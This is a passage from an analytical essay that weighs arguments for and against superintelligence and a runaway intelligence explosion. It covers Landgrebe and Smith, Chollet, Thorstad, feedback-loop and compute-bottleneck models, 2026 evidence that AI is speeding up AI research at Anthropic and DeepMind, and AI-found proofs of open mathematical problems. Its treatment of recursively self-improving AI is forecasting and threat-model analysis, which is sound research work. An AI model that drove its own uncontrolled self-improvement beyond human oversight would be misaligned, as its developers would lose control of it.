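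Another difficulty is that Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex. That includes the weather, which forecasters can usefully predict several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such partial models of complex systems exist, and count language models among them. To rule out superintelligence, they would have to show that no collection of partial models could ever outperform people, who may have only partial models themselves.

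### Universal approximation and the simulated brain

One common answer to Landgrebe and Smith relies on a theorem about neural networks. Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved around 1989 that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function *f* as closely as anyone likes on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The network computes

*g*(*x*) = *C* · *σ*(*Ax* + *b*),

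where *A*, *b* and *C* contain adjustable numbers and *σ* is a fixed curve that each hidden neuron applies. For almost any curve that isn't a polynomial, and for any error *ε* above zero, some number of neurons and some choice of *A*, *b* and *C* keeps *g* within *ε* of *f* everywhere on the set. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can therefore represent it.

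Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem shows only that suitable numbers exist. Training might never find them, as Blum and Rivest's result about three neurons illustrates. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem concerns a fixed function on a limited domain, whereas the domain of a complex system shifts and there may be no stable function to approximate.

This second reply is less convincing, because a fixed rule can cope with changing circumstances if the circumstances are part of its input. A chess program can apply the same rule to every position and play well in games that nobody has played before. Similarly, a function could take in everything said so far in a conversation, including the point where someone changed their mind. There are only finitely many texts up to any given length, so the domain can be limited and still contain far more conversations than people will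 ever have.

A deeper answer to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, is closely related to the physical thesis that Fox defends. The principle implies that a universal computer, perhaps a quantum one, could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so unlike Lucas, they accept that the mind is physical. They make three other objections.

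First, the principle is indeed a conjecture, and Fox likewise holds that evidence supports the related Church–Turing thesis but nobody can prove it. The principle is still the view that best fits known physics, and pointing out that it is unproven is not enough to show that superintelligence is impossible.

Their second objection is the strongest. Running the simulation would require the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and for the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that, but only an exact copy of one particular brain would need it. No two babies start in the same physical state, and nearly all grow up to be intelligent. So intelligence can't depend on getting 10²⁶ particles exactly right, and a coarser emulation might be enough.

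The third is that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't predict an open environment. The same is true of the original brain. If the simulation behaved as intelligently as the person it was copied from, it would already be a human-level AI, whether or not anyone could use it to forecast what other people will do.

Landgrebe and Smith also narrow their own claim when they answer the physicists. They say they don't consider a complex system's dynamics uncomputable "once known", and describe their position as "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". Although they use the word "mathematically", they are defending a claim of permanent practical impossibility. No theorem in their paper shows that the models will stay out of reach. They instead make a forecast about human ingenuity, saying they do not think the human mind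 can create such mathematics, even with the help of optimisation algorithms.

### Beating people without modelling them

Even if nobody ever produces an adequate model of a human brain, superintelligence would still be possible if a machine could outperform people by other means. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain, and a calculator works nothing like a person doing long division. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion is about reproducing the behaviour of the human system, but for most tasks the result matters, not how it is reached. A machine that proves a theorem or designs a bridge needs a model of the mathematics or the bridge rather than a model of the brain.

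The good regulator theorem, from control theory, does not require a machine to model the people it outperforms. The theorem concerns devices that control something, as a thermostat controls a room, and it implies that the simplest of the best possible controllers must contain a kind of model of what it controls. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that this applies to optimal control, not to control that is good enough. Even for optimal control, the model has to be of the system being controlled, not of a rival controller. A machine could run a power station better than the current staff without any model of the staff.

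Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger for tasks that depend on understanding people, such as negotiation or therapy. They have argued since before their book that a conversation keeps creating new contexts and that the speakers' intentions shift. A machine would need some understanding of people to do these tasks well. But a human negotiator doesn't have a complete mathematical model of the other party either, and a machine only has to understand that party better to beat the negotiator.

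### People live in the same shifting world

People face a changing world as much as machines do. In early 2020, no doctor had years of experience with COVID-19, and no image-reading program had trained on scans of it. If such changes made intelligent action impossible for anything that learns from the past, people couldn't act intelligently either.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains are different. They write that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the brain can respond adequately to them "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. The lack of preparation is doubtful, since human brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and take two decades to mature. More importantly, they thereby concede that a physical object can cope with a complex, shifting world without having a complete mathematical model of it. By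 their own account, the brain's dynamics would be computable if anyone knew them. So they can't argue that no program could cope with such a world, only that nobody will find one that does.

Evolution, which Chalmers also appealed to, produced such an object without mathematics. Machine learning resembles evolution in that engineers don't have to write down the model they want. They set up a process that adjusts a network until it works, often without understanding the result. This weakens the argument that people can't build what they can't describe in equations, though it doesn't prove that training will produce what evolution did.

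Landgrebe and Smith also say that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how that guides most of what people do. Nobody has written most of it down, but babies learn to walk without written data, and a robot can generate data by trying things and recording what happens. In any case, superintelligence is about cognitive tasks, so a machine might qualify while remaining physically clumsy.

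One of their predictions is specific enough to check. They expect that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, that are absent from the training material. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports a relevant experiment. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI announced a disproof nearly a month after releasing GPT-5.5 Pro, so the model couldn't have seen a public disproof in training. The researchers turned off web search and had the model brainstorm, work out an approach and review the result. In all eight independent trials, the model produced a correct or essentially correct disproof. The proofs differed from one another and didn't merely repeat earlier ones by AI.

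That is hard to reconcile with the prediction about absent sequences. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that mathematics is a logic system in their sense, with rules that stay fixed while the machine is working. A closer test of their theory would be whether AI can do sustained work in a setting that keeps changing, such as running a business through a recession or treating patients in the first weeks of an epidemic.

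## The claim that an intelligence explosion cannot happen

The arguments from logic and complexity are about whether anyone could build a superintelligent machine. Other critics leave that open but doubt that AI improving AI at an accelerating rate will produce one, as many people expect. Their case is stronger, partly because other technologies provide a long record of how research speeds up and slows down.

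### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

Good expected an explosion because a machine that outdid people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, but repeated improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose a machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some test, the successor designs one that scores 5 points higher than itself, and the next gain is 2.5 points. Every machine improves on its designer, but if the gains keep halving, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Even if every gain were 10 points, progress would slow if each machine took twice as long to design as the one before.

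Chalmers tried to fill this gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference was small. Both replies seem right, and one example can't establish that returns stay high over many generations of machines.

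### Chollet on brains and civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming tool Keras, published the best-known essay against the explosion in November 2017. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the essay's title at the time as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet's website now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. The newer title suits the argument better, since most of it concerns how self-improving systems usually behave.

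Chollet thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he describes a clever person raised in the jungle as "but a hairless ape". On this view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. He adds that people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, as they would if brainpower were enough. He also argues that no individual could build an AI from scratch because that takes a civilisation, so he expects that no single AI will build a better one by itself.

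Yudkowsky answers that human brains are too alike to tell us much about other minds. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than anyone else's, or ten thousand times faster. Inferring the limits of intelligence from the cleverest humans, he argues, is like concluding that nobody could walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. He answers the point about civilisation with the board game Go, which people had studied for centuries. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with no human games to learn from, and after three days of playing against itself it played far better than the best humans.

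This refutes the general rule that no single system can outdo the accumulated work of civilisation. It is less convincing about AI research, because a Go program can play millions of games cheaply and each game ends with a clear result, while an AI researcher may need weeks and thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works. Chollet's point about surroundings is therefore most persuasive when applied to experiments. The jungle comparison is weaker, since an AI working inside a leading company would have its code, its computers and most of the published literature.

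Chollet's other main argument is about the pace of science. Science produces better instruments and computers, which help science improve, so he regards science as perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Yet he thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, even though the effort going into science grew. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

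Nobody has a unit for progress in physics, so "about as much" is a matter of judgment. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet's estimate for recent decades, but blames bureaucracy and the fact that every new scientist has to learn everything from the beginning. Bureaucracy is a poor explanation, since Thorstad's figures suggest that the same pattern appears in many fields. Yudkowsky also points out that the world economy is self-reinforcing and has grown exponentially, which is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system does that.

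### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he rejects the claim that intelligence will grow in the way an explosion requires. A quantity that grows exponentially rises by the same percentage every year. It takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubles every two years. Most models of an explosion instead use hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising and the quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

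Growth can follow a curve toward infinity for a while and then slow down. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues projected from past trends that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations later expected it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's best evidence is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. From 1971 to 2014, chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity about every two years, as Moore's law predicts, but they needed far more money and people to do it because their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers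 would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a computation, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's argument about performance is weaker. He cites research that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. For chess and Go, whether the gains are linear depends on the unit. Players are ranked by Elo rating, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Linear gains were also enough for chess programs to surpass every human player.

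He concludes that a claim as extraordinary as the explosion needs extraordinary evidence, which its advocates haven't provided. He doesn't say it is physically impossible. The claim he disputes is also very ambitious, because it involves machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and building a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans might require only that kind of research.

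### Kaplan's browser and where growth stops

Kaplan illustrates the argument from limits with a web browser. In Persuasion, he imagines writing one that takes ten seconds to load a page, then cutting the time to one second, and then to a tenth of a second. He can never make it load the page before the user asks, so its speed has a hard limit. He thinks self-improving AI would reach a limit too, though he calls it "entirely feasible" for AI systems to improve themselves step by step.

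Kaplan is right that growth must stop somewhere, and Yudkowsky agrees that even the smartest mind would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. But the browser in Kaplan's example became a hundred times faster before it got near its limit, and by then it was much quicker than any librarian fetching a book. Its limit is that it can't answer a request before receiving it, which has nothing to do with human ability. Someone who wants to rule out superintelligence has to argue that growth must stop near the human level, and the example gives no reason to think so.

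Yudkowsky calls the mistaken inference "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit.

The browser also lacks the feedback that the dispute is about, because a faster browser doesn't make Kaplan much better at writing browsers. Programmers couldn't remove the limit, but real browsers sometimes get round it by guessing which link the user will click next and loading that page before the user asks for it.

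### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard model of research that can settle what the critics need to prove. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute, and let *R* be the research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant.

- λ (lambda) measures the returns to effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ.
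- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

While humans do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, better software means more research from the same chips. If effort rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to

*A*^(λ−β),

and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

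| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 15 years |

With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. All the doublings together would take 1/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 7.7, times as long as the first, so infinitely many would fit into less than four years. The model must break down before then, since nothing real becomes infinite, but it might hold for ten or twenty doublings first. With λ at 0.7, the software still improves without end, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

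An explosion only requires λ to be larger than β. It doesn't require a λ above 1, which would look odd because twice as many researchers seldom do more than twice as much. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first.

The drug and chip figures are strong evidence that β is above zero, but β has to be at least as large as λ to prevent an explosion. Science done by humans also isn't direct evidence of what happens when research effort grows with the results. Chollet's history of science is compatible with either outcome.

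Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made the most detailed case that the loop could be strong enough. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared past improvements in AI software with the growth in research effort behind them. They concluded that feedback could plausibly overcome the diminishing returns. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the ratio of λ to β at about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so it could easily be below the threshold of 1.

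In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) reaches a much lower figure, calculating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Estimates this far apart suggest that nobody has measured the quantity well.

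### Compute as a bottleneck

The simple model also leaves out the compute that AI research needs for experiments. A million copies of an AI researcher can think of new training methods, but they have to test them on chips to find out which ones work. If the chips are already busy, adding researchers may only lengthen the queue of experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Let *K* be compute and *R* be researchers, both starting at 1 and equally important. Research output is then

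*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*R*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *R*. If compute stays fixed, adding researchers has these effects:

| σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With no limit on researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |

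If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a shortage of compute caps what any number of researchers can do, but if it is above 1, clever people or programs can mostly make up for the shortage.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity σ. They fitted two models to data on the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The first model counts all research compute equally and gave a σ of about 2.6, which would allow an explosion. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading AI models of the day, which have grown enormously. It gave a σ of roughly zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

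The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Four companies over a decade provide at most a few dozen data points, none from a period when AI did much of the research.

Forethought's researchers argue that compute would be less of an obstacle than the pessimistic figure implies. AI researchers could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale and learn more from each. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. This argument sounds right for ideas that work at every size, but it is weaker for methods that look good in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers can't always tell in advance which those are.

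People are also spending heavily to ease the compute bottleneck. If it persists, progress would depend on how fast companies build and install chips. That could rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone without stopping AI from improving.

### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work at some leading companies. In *The window for action may close*, Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports on a September paper in which more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They cite an estimate by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that AI did 26% of its research and development with only light human supervision in August, up from 1% in March. Anthropic based this estimate on its own models' ratings, according to its September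 post. The figure measures how much of the work AI does, and research need not speed up in proportion.

The same problem affects counts of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applied several economic models to this figure and concluded that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His estimate assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

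METR later studied the pace of progress directly, using internal data and staff interviews, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the change but cited no decisive evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate of the speed-up runs from about 1.3 to 3 times.

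Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz writes that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. He also concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

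If the estimate is right, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI progress comes partly from larger training runs, which AI hadn't accelerated, so software progress had to become perhaps 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra then assumes that compute and labour matter equally, as in the table's σ = 1 row. Output then rises with the square root of labour, so labour had to increase 4 to 9 times. Because the easy ideas were also running out faster, Cotra's final guess is about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

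On these numbers, a roughly tenfold increase in effective labour doubled the pace of progress. That counts against the view that compute shortages prevent any acceleration. It doesn't yet amount to an explosion, because a one-time gain from AI taking over coding could also produce a single increase in speed. Cotra points out that ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. It would have to grow faster than that to produce an explosion.

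By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant gains since the October report, or he may have been using the phrase loosely for AI that helps its developers. His remark is weaker evidence than the steady index. The two companies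 may also have been at different stages.

Whether the speed-up continues depends partly on tasks that AI has not yet taken over. METR measures progress on long tasks by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that can be checked. These results mostly concern software, and it is hard to measure how long people take on such long tasks. For its January suite, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

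The November study also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to investigate stays a human job, it could become the part of the process that nobody can speed up.

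Another experiment makes that less likely. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Compared with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This matters for the compute bottleneck because a lab that needs fewer experiments can make more progress with the chips it has. But the problems were already chosen, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can find a good problem for itself, which is closer to what it failed to do for METR.

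Well-informed people still disagree about where AI progress is heading. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. In a debate Patel published three days later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance of an explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Naam had written in September that he saw no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment makes that remark out of date for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his estimate that the loop is too weak to cause runaway progress. A year of faster progress could come from a strong loop or from a weak one that recently got a large push.

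### Superintelligence without an explosion

If the sceptics are right about the loop and λ is only 0.7, AI software would still improve about a thousandfold in fifteen years in the table above, even with no new chips and no help from human researchers. Nobody knows how many doublings lie between the best human experts and a machine that greatly outperforms them, but fifteen years of slowing progress could be enough, and more chips would shorten that time.

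AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human at Go without anything resembling an AI redesigning itself, as Yudkowsky himself notes. Its developers wrote a good learning program and ran it.

Several people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen still expect AI to match or surpass humans. Chollet wrote in 2017 that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI", over a long time and with the work of countless people. Erdil's central estimate for the full automation of human work is 2040, later than many forecasts. In a preface to Naam's essay, the economics writer Noah Smith says he is agnostic about the explosion but expects AI to be strongly superhuman in most or all respects soon, with or without one.

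So even a proof that an explosion can't happen would leave superintelligence possible, unless the critic could also rule out getting there slowly.

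## What AI systems had shown by late 2026

People can check some of the sceptics' claims against what AI systems have done. If machines' abilities have nothing in common, a model's score on one test should be little help in predicting its score on another. If machines can't cope with anything missing from their training data, they shouldn't be able to solve problems that nobody has solved before.

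### Whether AI abilities rise together

Spearman found the general factor by comparing many people's scores on many tests. Researchers can do the same with AI models in place of people. One common method, principal component analysis, searches for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If *K* tests count equally and all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, that sum captures a share of

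(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

The share is 1/5, or 20%, even when the five tests are unrelated (*r* = 0). If they correlate at 0.71, it is (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5, or about 77%.

Epoch AI publishes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, a fitted curve gives the score expected at each level of the index, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the index's data. The first component captured about half the variation, and all its main benchmarks had positive weights. Even benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, typically ranked models in a similar order, with a median correlation of 0.68.

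Other researchers found a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used the largest number of separate models. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) studied how the factor changed over time, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) included tests meant to resemble paid work.

| Study | AI models | Tests | Share of variation explained |
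|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once, with different reasoning settings. In people, the general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variation, according to Krakauer, so it is at least as strong in AI models.

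AI models' abilities are correlated partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. The factor still reflects real improvement in newer models, but these results don't explain why so many abilities improved together.

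Epoch AI's analysis distinguishes two explanations for why models' scores on different tasks correlate. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. If coding and translation had nothing in common, but every company gained ten points a year in both, the two scores would still correlate perfectly across several years of models.

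The variation left after the main factor slightly favours the contingent explanation. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker component that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and without similar effort in mathematics, its models weren't exceptional at it.

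Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight. The standard criteria supported only one factor in Zhu's own data, but using several predicted a model's score on an unseen test slightly better. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test batteries that aren't diverse enough. Krakauer reports that the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among four later ones. Four models are far too few to establish a decline.

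Together, the studies are good evidence that one number can usefully summarise a language model's capability relative to other language models. That counts against the strongest version of Kaplan's view, that nobody can meaningfully combine scores on different tasks. But it doesn't put people on the same scale. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and most have similar designs, so their scores might rise together for reasons that don't apply to people or to other kinds of machine. No single ranking fits both people and models, because most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse.

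Superintelligence doesn't require a general factor, because a machine could beat people at each task for a different reason. If its abilities had separate causes, though, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately. Epoch AI's author doubts there is any limit in principle to how much developers can train a model to do, but expects progress to stay broad only as long as they can fund it.

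### Problems that nobody had solved

Early in 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what AI could do. By December, AI had solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*. The hypothesis implies that for every *x* from 2,657 upwards, the estimate is off by less than

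√*x* × ln *x* / (8π).

For example, the formula gives about 78,628 primes up to one million, and the true number is 78,498. The error is 130, and the maximum under the hypothesis is about 550. A computer can check any one case, but a proof has to cover infinitely many cases.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result shows what a mathematician and an AI could do together, but it is hard to tell how far Claude would have got alone.

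The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Developers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, spent a day checking it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. For the last check they used several programs written by different people in different programming languages. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

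Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces match continuously if nearby points in one always correspond to nearby points in the other. Some spaces that match continuously don't match smoothly, because a smooth match must also have no creases. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model constructed a space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers this one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that.

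On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns problems that are too hard to solve exactly, so people settle for approximate answers. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof used a completely new and bizarre construction.

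A systematic count suggests that these were more than a few lucky successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Counterexamples, which might have been the easier part of the work, made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

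### Whether machines can handle the new

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, because nobody had written one down. Every proof a model finds for such a problem therefore counts against Landgrebe and Smith's forecast that machines can't handle sequences absent from their training. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also has to be right at every step.

Some of OpenAI's proofs reuse published methods, so a critic could answer that the models only rearrange what mathematicians have already done. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from his own papers in two of the October proofs, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's second proof about four-dimensional spheres likewise uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison had defined with two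 colleagues (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). But Sauer was stunned that the model had used his trick on two such different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". He also mentions a common saying that mathematicians themselves have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. If reusing other people's tools in unexpected places doesn't count as handling new problems, then most human mathematicians can't handle them either.

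In one case, AI reached an answer that many experts had ruled out. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers grows roughly as *n*^*ω*, and mathematicians had been trying to find *ω* since the 1960s. The method taught in schools gives an exponent of 3. In November, OpenAI proved that *ω* is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. A system that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would probably have given 2.

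None of this shows that AI can do everything people can. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it has fixed rules and a computer can check each attempt, so a model can fail many times and still reach a correct answer. A manager deciding whether to close a factory gets one attempt and may never learn whether the decision was right.

### Contaminated and broken tests

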